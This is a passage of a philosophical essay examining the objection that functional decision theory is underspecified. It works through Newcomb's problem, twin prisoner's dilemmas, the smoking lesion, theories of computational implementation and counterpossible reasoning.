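# The underspecification objection to functional decision theory

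## What the three theories ask, and what the objection says

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Most decision theorists agree that she should maximise expected utility, a weighted average of how good the possible results of a choice are, but they disagree about the weights. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act that would bring about the best expected results. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that she should choose the output of her decision algorithm that would have the best expected results. Her decision algorithm is the mathematical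 function from situations to choices that she computes when she decides.

Critics object that FDT is underspecified because its statement omits something needed to derive a recommendation from it. An agent who follows FDT has to evaluate what would have happened if her algorithm had selected each option that it does not in fact select. But a mathematical function has its outputs necessarily. If the algorithm outputs "take one box" in some situation, asking what would have happened if it had output "take two boxes" is rather like asking what would have happened if 6288 + 1048 had not equaled 7336. A conditional whose "if" part could not have been true is a counterpossible, and the critics say that nobody has explained how to evaluate the ones FDT requires.

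### One formula, three probabilities

Suppose that an agent can perform one of several acts and is unsure which of several states the world is in. An act a and a state s together settle an outcome, which has some utility u(a, s) for her. The expected utility of a is the sum, over all the states, of probability times utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) · u(a, s)

The small subscript on P carries the whole dispute. P is the agent's probability function as it stands, and Pₐ is what she gets when she revises it for the option a. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a formula of this shape for each theory, and the formulas differ only in the revision:

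- EDT: Pₐ(s) = P(s | a)
- CDT: Pₐ(s) = P(s | do(Act = a))
- FDT: Pₐ(s) = P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a))

In the EDT version, she conditions on performing a. She discards every possibility in which she does not perform a, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1, and finds the resulting probability of s. This changes the probability of anything correlated with the act, even if the act has no influence on it.

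The "do" in the CDT version comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent sets the variable Act to the value a, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and updates only the probabilities of what lies downstream. (Many causal decision theorists do without graphs and use the probability that s would obtain if she performed a, but the differences do not matter yet.) Yudkowsky and Soares use a simple case to show how this differs from conditioning. An agent may keep either a $1 note or a $100 note. Learning that she kept the $1 note would suggest that she knew something, perhaps that somebody nearby was paying $1,000 apiece for such notes. But if she were to keep the $1 note as things are, she would just end up with $99 less.

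FDT keeps Pearl's operation but applies it to a different variable, FDT(P,G), which stands for the output of the agent's decision function when its inputs are her probabilities P and her graph G. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Besides causal relations, the graph now has to show everything that depends on the function's output, including the behaviour of any other system that computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems has a "subjunctive dependence" on a function that both compute.

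They also rely on a remark by James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, that rival decision theories share an account of value but differ over the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts. On this picture, Joyce's general theory leaves open the rule for getting from P to Pₐ, and each decision theory supplies its own. The critics complain that FDT supplies a symbol instead of a rule.

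### Three test problems

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor left before the agent's choice.

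An agent who follows EDT treats one-boxing as strong evidence that B is full. She expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on two-boxing, so she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000 in their EDT calculation and $990,000 in their FDT calculation; the second is correct.) An agent who follows CDT reasons that nothing she does now can affect the contents of B. If p is her probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so she two-boxes whatever p is.

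The FDT agent one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor works from an accurate model of the agent's decision function. When the agent supposes that her function outputs "one-box", she therefore also supposes that the prediction changes with her act, and the chance of a full box becomes 99%. When she supposes "two-box", it becomes 1%. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the EDT agent's, but she calculates them by intervening on her function's output, and she would ignore a correlation that did not come from the function.

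In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, since the twin will do whatever the agent does, and $1,000,000 beats $1,000. CDT recommends defecting. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth $1,000,000q and defecting is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. For the underspecification objection, however, they differ slightly, because the twin runs the agent's own algorithm by stipulation, whereas the predictor has only a representation of it.

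Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, unlike Newcomb's problem, seems to favor CDT over EDT. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard telling, a follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, and a follower of CDT smokes because smoking adds $1,000 and changes nothing else that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares get these two verdicts by relabelling their model of Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing and cancer in place of an empty box.

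They cannot simply relabel the FDT model, because the cancer does not depend on the agent's decision function, so the arrow from the function to the prediction has no counterpart. They have to build a new model in which the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and so which of two decision functions she is running. She cannot tell by introspection which it is. Suppose an agent has the taste for smoking, and let p be her probability that she has the lesion. Supposing that the smoking-lover's function outputs "smoke" does not change p. It changes her payoff only if she is running that function, in which case it adds $1,000. Smoking therefore has an expected advantage of p × $1,000, and she smokes.

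Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion example "badly confused", because it requires an agent to choose without knowing her own desires, and they grant that a defender of EDT can fairly complain about it. But it illustrates their aim, which is to recommend both one-boxing and smoking from a single rule. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent must either one-box and refrain from smoking or two-box and smoke. FDT is supposed to avoid this dilemma because a predictor's prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that a lesion does not. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some independent evidence that the problems differ. A CDT agent who could bind herself early enough would gladly sign a contract to one-box, but would refuse one that bound her not to smoke. This does seem to show a difference that matters to choice, but it does not supply the general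 method FDT needs for distinguishing predictor-like things from lesion-like things.

### How the objection arose

The people who proposed FDT were the first to point out the gap. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), the 18 March post announcing *Cheating Death in Damascus*, described FDT as consistently outperforming both of its rivals. But in the manuscript's abstract, Soares and Levinstein warn that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals (counterpossibles about logical or mathematical facts, such as what an algorithm outputs) and a theory of when two algorithms are similar. In the body, they concede that neither theory yet exists in full and that FDT cannot succeed without one, unless somebody finds another way to specify it. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) omits this warning.

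In the manuscript, Soares and Levinstein also offer a defence. They maintain that what depends on what is clear in all the problems they discuss, and that any acceptable theory of logical counterfactuals will keep all copies of a function in "subjunctive lock-step". This means that if one copy had returned a different answer to some input, every other copy would have returned that answer too.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point in two places. After explaining that FDT requires counterpossible reasoning, they call the lack of a satisfactory account of it "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about open conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range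 of questions, about how predictors and the like would respond to her algorithm. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a mathematician exploring an open conjecture does not know whether it is true, whereas an agent who has worked out what her algorithm outputs must still say what would have followed from an output she knows it does not give.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the other concession when they present the equations. Ideally, they write, FDT would have an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates P to represent the scenario in which that sentence is true. They do not know how to define one, so they require that the agent be given a graph G that already shows how a change in a logical variable would affect everything else, and they apply Pearl's "do" operator to that graph. Pearl has explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no one has explained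 how to infer graphs of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. They describe the task as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They therefore claim to have a step-by-step procedure only given a probabilistic model of the world and a theory of subjunctive dependencies.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. He later published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018). Among other objections, he wrote that the paper tells the reader to suppose a mathematical falsehood without explaining how to compute probabilities under that supposition, and that he knew of no good model for supposing impossible propositions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) used a dagger to denote FDT's revision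 of probabilities, but said he was not claiming that the symbol's meaning was clear. He thought that calling the missing account of the counterfactuals an open problem understated the difficulty. FDT, he argued, is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", because without that account it is indeterminate what follows from FDT even in the examples that motivate it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) puts the objection most bluntly, calling the theory "devoid of genuine content" in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Newcomb's predictor is unlikely to be running exactly the agent's algorithm, the essay argues, and will instead be running some other function that usually agrees with it. Suppose the agent's algorithm outputs "one-box". Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle whether the other function also outputs "two-box" in the impossible world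 where the agent's algorithm does, and concludes that there is "literally no situation" in which anyone can get the right answer out of FDT. That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because a footnote in the same essay exempts cases in which the outputs of two algorithms correlate perfectly. The twin prisoner's dilemma, with its perfect twin, appears to be one of these cases.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply on the Alignment Forum, grants that FDT may suffer from "under-definedness" but argues that one can build well-defined variants that achieve FDT's aims. So the parties largely agree that something is missing but disagree about how bad that is.

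### Four charges

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "underspecified" covers at least four charges, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

The mildest is that FDT is unfinished. No one has written down a general rule that takes a supposed output and returns a revised probability function. The theory's own proponents accept this. But an unfinished theory can settle some cases, much as a statute with gaps in it settles the cases that its clauses do cover. If copies of a function move together, and if the payoffs stay as they are, then cooperation with a perfect twin follows, and one needs no general theory of counterpossibles to see it. (The second "if" is not idle. MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine the closest world in which a truth of arithmetic fails, he imagines a world without atoms.)

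A further claim is that the missing facts do not exist. On this view, whether the predictor's function would have changed along with the agent's is indeterminate. The question has no correct answer, so anyone who "completed" FDT would be adopting a convention rather than discovering a fact. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog both hold this view, but they do not always distinguish it from the milder charge that FDT lacks an account of the counterfactuals. In the passage about the promissory note, MacAskill infers from the lack of an account that FDT's implications are indeterminate. That does not follow, because people made true and false causal claims long before anybody had a decent theory of causal inference. Establishing indeterminacy requires an argument that nothing could make an answer correct. MacAskill offers one elsewhere in his essay, about whether two calculators with different sign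 conventions run the same algorithm.

Schwarz's report provides grounds for a charge of incoherence. If the agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing that her algorithm gives an output it does not give, she is certain of the axioms and also certain of the negation of something they entail. No classical probability function permits this. If she instead gives up her certainty in the axioms, and is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, then in Schwarz's words "all bets are off". This worry would remain even if there were a plain fact about what the predictor would have done, because it concerns Pₐ in the expected utility formula, which is supposed to be a probability function and on this argument is not one. The worry also threatens the appeal to Joyce, whose representation theorem assumes, as Schwarz points out, that supposing something preserves probabilistic coherence.

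The facts might also exist and fit together, but be impossible for any agent to discover. The critics say less about this possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect raise it themselves when they admit that nobody knows how to infer subjunctive dependence from observation. How much it should worry them depends on what FDT is for. MacAskill borrows from moral philosophy a distinction between a criterion of rightness, which sorts right choices from wrong ones, and a decision procedure, which a person can follow. In chess, checkmate settles who has won, but "checkmate your opponent" is poor advice about the next move. A decision theory that depended on unlearnable facts might still be a correct criterion, but it would be useless as a procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim to provide a procedure.

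### What a derivation has to contain

One can see where each charge applies by trying to derive a recommendation from FDT. There are four things to do:

1. Find which systems run the agent's algorithm, or something near enough to it.
2. Suppose that the algorithm gives a certain output, including outputs that it does not give.
3. Work out what else would change under that supposition and what would stay put.
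4. Compute the expected utility of each output and choose the best.

Only the last is routine, and all three theories share it. The charge of incoherence concerns the act of supposing. The charge that the facts do not exist can apply to the search for other systems that run the algorithm and to the question of what else would change, and a critic could make it about only one of these.

Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly ask that rival theories be held to the same standard. A causal decision theorist also needs a graph, or some other account of what depends causally on the act. An evidential decision theorist needs conditional probabilities, including probabilities conditional on acts she is nearly sure she will not perform. If FDT merely takes another kind of input, then the complaint that it leaves the source of that input unspecified applies to every theory of this sort. The objection has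 special force against FDT only if FDT's input is less well defined than the inputs to the other two theories.

In the worked version of Newcomb's problem, the verdict depends almost entirely on the graph supplied as input. The agent's graph has an arrow from the output of her decision function to the predictor's prediction, and with this arrow one-boxing wins by $979,000. If the arrow is removed and the rest of the model stays the same, two-boxing wins by $1,000, which is CDT's verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares include the arrow because they assume the predictor accurately represents the agent's algorithm. Whether it belongs there depends on what it takes for one physical system to run, or to represent, the algorithm that another one runs.

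## Finding which systems run the agent's algorithm

An FDT agent needs to know where else her algorithm runs, because every system that runs it would behave differently if its output were different. Under FDT, she should cooperate with another player whose brain computes her decision function, but defect, as CDT also recommends, if the other player's choices merely tend to match hers. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators computing 6288 + 1048. Their outputs depend on the same fact of arithmetic even if the calculators are on opposite sides of the globe, whereas if both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on anything in common. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify what it takes for a physical system to compute a function, and in a footnote they decline to take a position on what computations are.

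The search would be easy to describe if the world were made of source code. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forerunner of FDT, Dai (2009) supposes that the universe is a program P and that an artificial agent is a subroutine S of it. When the agent receives an input X, it finds every place where P calls S with X and chooses the output whose effects on the run of P it most prefers. The physical world is not written in code, so applying this procedure to it requires a way to decide which physical systems count as calls to S.

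### Two calculators

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact about which systems run the agent's algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a second one from a foreign land, which is identical except that it shows a minus sign when the first doesn't and omits it when the first does. Given 6288 + 1048, the first displays 7336 and the second displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in the foreign land as it does here, the second calculator adds the numbers and negates the result, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, both calculators add and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact, beyond the two physical processes, that could settle whether the calculators run the same algorithm.

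The habits of the people who use the foreign calculator might settle how to read its symbols, but a twin's brain has no users, and FDT is about brains and simulations at least as much as calculators. MacAskill concludes that even when Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent, whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice about how to read its symbols, and so does whether she should one-box or two-box.

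The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in *What Program Are You?* (2009) to timeless decision theory, the predecessor of FDT that Yudkowsky later set out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). In that theory, too, an agent treats her decision as the output of an abstract computation. Hanson points out that a physical object can be divided into a program and its data in many ways. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its data are the arrangement of its particles. An agent who saw herself that way would choose as though she controlled every object in the universe. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is its own program with no data, and she would choose as though she controlled only the state she is in. An astronomical number of divisions lie in between, and different ones can lead to different recommendations.

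### When a physical system runs a program

An earlier version of both objections appears in the philosophy of computation. On the simplest account of implementation, the mapping account, a physical system runs a program if its physical states can be mapped onto the program's states so that the two sequences of states correspond step by step. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost anything meets this condition.

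Suppose a two-state program goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. Over the same seven minutes, light, gravity and other outside influences on a rock keep changing, so the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇. If we map s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ onto A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ onto B, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the program, so it has run the program. The same method works for any program of this kind that takes no input. For programs with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded only that a system with the right input-output behaviour runs every program that has that behaviour. This more limited conclusion is the one that bears on FDT, because decision functions take inputs.

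David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules for states it never enters and inputs it never receives. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did over seven minutes. Chalmers found this requirement too weak by itself, because any object containing something like a clock and a dial meets it for every program without inputs. He therefore added a condition on inner structure. A state of a serious program is a list of parts, such as the contents of its memory cells. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the program's rules require, whatever combination of states they are in. A rock has no parts that work this way. Chalmers accepted that one system could run several programs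 at once, as long as it did not run all of them.

### How far this narrows the search

Chalmers's conditions rule out rocks, but they don't settle whether MacAskill's two calculators run the same algorithm. Under either mapping, the foreign calculator displays what it should for any sum typed into it, and its circuits affect one another as they should. The mappings differ only in what the final symbol stands for. Preferring simple mappings to complicated ones, which some people suggest as a way to exclude rocks, doesn't help either, because a mapping that reverses a sign is also very simple.

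The condition on inner structure also excludes systems that FDT needs to count as running the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that their two calculators "may differ in design". If one adds in binary and the other in decimal, their inner parts do not correspond, and at the finest level they run different programs. Newcomb's predictor is a harder case because he has only a representation of the agent's algorithm. This could be notes on scratch paper, whose parts do not causally interact as the parts of the agent's brain do. A defender of FDT can say that all these systems share some coarser program. Chalmers would allow this, but the defender then has to say how coarse a program may be, and more systems qualify as it gets coarser.

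How many other systems compute the agent's decision function depends on how freely one may interpret their inputs and outputs. Suppose the function assigns one of two options to each of ten situations. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such assignments, so an unrelated process with ten inputs and two outputs would match the agent's by chance about once in a thousand times. But if one may relabel the inputs and outputs at will, assignments differ only in how many situations get each option, which leaves six kinds, from an even split to ten against none. With a single situation there is only one kind, so any process with two possible outcomes computes the agent's function.

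This gives some force to MacAskill's further worry. He says that even if a defender of FDT comes up with an account of implementation, almost any such account will imply that very many physical processes run very many algorithms at the same time. Some aspect of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. When she supposes that the algorithm gives a different output, she would then have to suppose that the economy changes too, and include the value of a recession or a boom in her calculation about two boxes. MacAskill thinks the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

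An economic process is clearly irrelevant if it matches the agent's algorithm only under a contrived reading of economic statistics, and Chalmers's conditions exclude most such matches. If the match is genuine, its irrelevance is less clear. A process that would have given the agent's answer whatever her situation had been would be very strange, but it would be like a calculator built by aliens at the far end of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two such calculators could depend on the same mathematics without any causal link between them. To be relevant, the process would also have to run the function on the agent's present input, since that is the only input for which she supposes a different output. So I think the difficult case is a process that, under a fairly natural reading, matches her function on many inputs but not all.

 

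### Do the readings disagree about anything that matters?

A reply under Hanson's post *What Program Are You?*, evidently by Yudkowsky, instead asks for a specific case in which it matters which computation an agent takes herself to be running, given that she may draw any mathematical inference she likes. Its example is someone who knows the circuit diagram of a pocket calculator, types in 3 + 3 and sees a 6. She may take this to show that 3 + 3 = 6, that circuits of this type produce that display, that 3 + 3 is even, or that 2 × 3 = 6. She may at first infer different things about a second calculator from each of these readings, but the inferences will never contradict one another if her reasoning is sound.

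MacAskill's calculators do not seem to be such a case. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 had come to 7337. The foreign device would have displayed −7337 whether it adds and writes positive numbers with a minus sign or adds and then negates. The choice between these readings affects whether the two devices run the same algorithm, but not what the screen would have shown. Similarly, imagine a simulation that prints "two" whenever the agent would take one box, and a predictor who knows this and fills the box when she sees "two". The box is full if the agent one-boxes, however the printout is interpreted.

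MacAskill's conclusion that the agent should two-box on one of the readings follows only if a system that runs a different function would not have changed if the agent's output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition suggests this, since it mentions only systems that compute the same function. But FDT doesn't need this assumption. The agent needs to know what would have changed, and a function defined as the negative of another would presumably have changed along with it. However, this reply moves the difficulty to a later step of the derivation, where algorithms that are merely similar to the agent's raise further problems.

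One participant in the discussion described a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that are not quite identical, and asked whether the first program should see itself as controlling both moves or only its own. The reply was that a spectator who knew something about both programs, and learned what one of them did, would have the same difficulty working out what the other did. That is true, but the spectator can use any evidence she has, including bare statistics. An FDT agent has to ignore some of that evidence, and the comparison doesn't show which evidence to ignore.

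Another participant proposed that FDT's predecessor take the division into program and data as an input, as EDT takes prior probabilities and CDT takes causal relations. The participant argued that most problems have an intuitively obvious division. Hanson answered that it rarely seemed obvious to him. This input would make it possible to derive a recommendation, but if Hanson is right, the division is not a belief about anything. Two agents with the same beliefs and desires could then get opposite advice because they divided program from data differently.

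Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied to MacAskill in 2019 that he would need facts about which computations are running even without functional decision theory. If an organism's suffering depends on which computations occur in it, as many philosophers of mind hold, there needs to be a fact about which computations those are. He thought the same was true of theories of self-location, which concern how confident an agent should be about which of several observers she is. He agreed with MacAskill that a good account should not imply that every system runs a great many algorithms at once, and he counted this problem among the main obstacles to finding such an account.

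Demski's reply makes it harder to deny that such facts exist, but only for people who think that minds are computations. FDT also still differs from its rivals, because a causal decision theorist can hold the same view of minds without relying on it to decide how many boxes to take. And judging what suffers may require different facts from applying FDT. Whether something suffers plausibly depends on the details of its internal workings, whereas FDT has to count a predictor with a notepad as tracking the agent's algorithm even if nothing in the notepad suffers or thinks.

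### The inference test

A commenter on LessWrong, replying to Bentham's Bulldog in 2026, proposed that two systems match if knowing the output of one helps you figure out the output of the other. This test doesn't require a theory of implementation, and MacAskill's calculators pass it. The commenter admits that it works only for programs hard enough to run that the shortcut is useful, since someone who already knows what both calculators will display learns nothing from either. But an agent needs the test only to find copies of herself, and she doesn't know what she will do while she is still deliberating.

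To show that this does not rest on statistical correlation, the commenter works through a prisoner's dilemma between twins. The agent sits in a red room and runs on a program written in the language C. Her twin sits in a blue room and runs on the same program written in "c", a language just like C except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. Write F(own room, other room) for the output of the agent's program and F′ for the twin's translated version. The agent reasons as follows:

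1. Suppose that F(red, blue) = cooperate. Then there is a complete record of the steps by which the program reached that output.
2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record. The result is still a legal record of the program's steps, so F(blue, red) = cooperate.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does, so F′(blue, red) = cooperate. The twin cooperates.

The same steps show that if F(red, blue) = defect, the twin defects. The agent therefore only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and she cooperates. She never has to write out the full record, which would be impossible because the record includes this reasoning.

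The colour swap assumes that the program treats the two colours alike. The variable FDT(P,G), on which the agent intervenes, includes her own model of the world. A twin who believes that she is in a blue room has a different model, so her output is strictly the value of a different variable. Step 2 relies on the assumption to connect the two variables. The assumption fails for a program that cooperates only if its own room's colour comes first alphabetically, since it would defect in the red room and cooperate in the blue one.

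The agent must also know that her twin's program is a translation of hers, and be able to prove that translation preserves behaviour. Otherwise she will miss a real copy. The 2009 reply to Hanson similarly accepts that agents with weaker logical reasoning overlook systems similar to themselves and do worse as a result. So under this test, whether two systems match depends on what the agent can work out. That is not the objective fact MacAskill asked for, but a theory that already gives advice relative to an agent's beliefs may not need one. A more serious assumption is that she can reason sensibly from whichever of the two suppositions turns out to be false, even though no record of the program's steps ends in the supposed output.

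The test as stated also admits systems that the derivation does not cover. A program that scans people for Skyrms's lesion would pass, because an agent who learns that she smokes can infer something about the result of her scan. FDT is meant to ignore that connection. One could tighten the test by admitting only inferences that the agent can prove from the programs themselves, as in the three steps above. This would keep the twin and exclude the scanner, but it would also exclude a predictor who is right 99% of the time by methods that the agent knows nothing about.

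### The identical person who defects

Bentham's Bulldog describes a person who is psychologically identical to the agent until the two play a prisoner's dilemma, in which that person defects. If the agent also defects, the two have run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. But if she cooperates, they have run different algorithms, so she should defect to avoid getting nothing.

The natural reply is that an agent who responds to what the other person did has an input that the other person lacked, so the two are not running the same algorithm on the same input. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this reply and asks instead what the agent has most objective reason to do, given all the facts, not just those she knows.

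Even so, the circle also needs the assumption that whether two people run the same algorithm depends on whether they make the same choice on this occasion. If two deterministic people compute the same function on the same inputs and one defects, so does the other. FDT's supporters can say that both should have cooperated, since both would have done so had the function's output been different. An agent who defected when she should have cooperated made the wrong choice, but this does not show that she runs a different algorithm from someone else who defected.

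Suppose that the two make different choices. Something must have differed, such as a chance event in one of their brains. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a calculator is still working out the same sum when a cosmic ray strikes its circuitry and changes the display. On this view, the defector runs the agent's algorithm but has malfunctioned. But one could equally say that the defector ran a slightly different algorithm without error. Choosing between these descriptions requires a standard for what a brain computes when it works properly, and psychological identity beforehand does not provide one. The case shows that FDT is missing such a standard, but it is not a paradox for the theory.

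### Same table or same procedure

The word "algorithm" is similarly underspecified. Two programs can give the same output for every input through different steps, as two calculators of different design do. They run the same algorithm if an algorithm is a table of inputs and outputs, but not if it is a procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares usually speak of a mathematical function, which suggests the table, but they also describe the decision function as "a collection of rules and methods", which suggests the procedure.

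Individuating algorithms by their steps makes copies rare. At Hanson's extreme, where each physical state is its own program, only the agent's own act depends on her output, and FDT agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. Individuating algorithms by their tables counts more distant systems as copies. Schwarz assumes that an agent who supposes that FDT recommends something supposes it for every FDT agent in history, and he describes a case where this has an unwelcome result. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children.

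A defender might object that the father and son have different inputs, since they have different names and live in different years, so a different output for the son need not mean a different output for the father. But twins in a red room and a blue room also have different inputs, and they were linked because their reasoning made no use of the colours. The same argument links the father and son if their reasoning makes no use of their names or the date. Anyone who relies on this argument to get cooperation between the twins must therefore either accept FDT's advice to the son or find a difference between the father and son that matters to their reasoning.

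## Supposing an output that the algorithm does not give

Once an FDT agent knows where her algorithm runs, she has to compare its possible outputs, only one of which it actually gives. If her algorithm outputs "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, then to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that the same algorithm, given the same inputs, outputs "two-box". *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a MIRI paper, describes this difficulty for a program running in a virtual world. The program is going to select exactly one action, so the question of what "would happen" if it selected a different one at first "seems ill-defined".

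The possibility of a malfunction doesn't help the FDT agent. If a cosmic ray makes her grab both boxes, her function still outputs "one-box". She has to suppose a different output from the function itself, not just a change in the brain that computes it, which means supposing something mathematically false.

### Why every counterpossible comes out true

The standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, makes this supposition useless to her. According to the theory, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if, among the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in all those most similar to the actual world. If A is impossible, there are no possible worlds where A holds and C fails, so the conditional is true whatever C is.

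*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) illustrates this with Thomas Hobbes, who wrongly believed that he had squared the circle. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, but false that if he had, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. On the standard theory both are true, because nobody can square the circle. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept this result, a position called vacuism. Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* (2021) treats the result as a puzzle for the standard theories, since counterpossibles seem to contribute to debates about causation, mathematics and science.

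Vacuism would ruin FDT's calculation. The most general formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give weights the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that it would result. The possible outcomes in Newcomb's problem are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. Suppose that the agent is certain that her function outputs "one-box". By vacuism, it is true that if the function output "two-box", she would get $1,001,000, and it is equally true that she would get each of the other amounts. If she gives all four conditionals probability 1, two-boxing is worth

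$1,001,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,000 + $0 = $2,002,000,

which is more than she could possibly win. Any other output that her function does not give gets the same figure, including "burn both boxes". One-boxing gets its ordinary value of $990,000. The formula therefore favors every output except the one the function gives, and it would do the same to an agent whose function outputs "two-box".

These four numbers add up to 4, so one might not call them probabilities. The usual alternative is imaging, which many causal decision theorists use to revise probabilities. Imaging moves the probability of each possible world to the nearest world or worlds where the supposition holds. If the supposition holds in no world, there is no world to move the probability to, and the expected utility of two-boxing is undefined.

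Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are not offering a theory of English conditionals. They regard the scenarios an agent constructs as tools for evaluating her options, comparable to "notes on scratch paper", and not as possible worlds that exist independently of her. They may therefore not have to follow the standard theory. But they still need a rule for how the agent should construct these scenarios, and the most familiar rule for reasoning from a mathematical falsehood doesn't help.

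### Proofs by contradiction and worlds without atoms

Mathematicians often suppose falsehoods to refute them. Schwarz gives the proof that there is no largest prime as an example. If there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together to get a number x. Dividing x + 1 by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so x + 1 would be a prime larger than the largest prime. Schwarz points out that mathematicians are prepared to accept every step, including the final contradiction, as something that would be the case if there were a largest prime. Whenever they can derive B from A, they accept that if A were the case, B would be.

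An FDT agent who reasoned like this could derive anything. Suppose that her function F outputs 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and that it in fact outputs 1.

1. Suppose that F outputs 2.
2. Working through F step by step shows that it outputs 1. So 1 = 2.
3. Subtract 1 from both sides. So 0 = 1.
4. Multiply both sides by a million. So 0 = 1,000,000, and an empty box holds as much as a full one.

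Schwarz concludes that FDT "is doomed" on this way of supposing, which implies that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square.

The natural response is that she should never have taken step 2. She isn't trying to refute her supposition, so she has no reason to work through F and confront the supposition with the result. This seems right about how people reason. Someone who wonders what a calculator would have displayed if 6288 + 1048 had been 7337 answers "7337" and does not go on to prove that 0 = 1. *Against Vacuism* defends the view that scientists already use counterpossibles that can be true or false, and that the same kind of reasoning extends to mathematics. But the agent can't simply avoid mathematical reasoning, because she has to get from the output of F to the contents of the box. Someone has to tell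 her which inferences she may draw on the way. (Some formal agents settle this by what they can and cannot prove.)

MacAskill's world without atoms raises a similar problem. He argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so much else would change if 6288 + 1048 = 7336 were false. Either mathematics as a whole would be radically different, or every mathematical proposition would be true, because everything follows from a contradiction. In both cases, he imagines a world with nothing of value in it.

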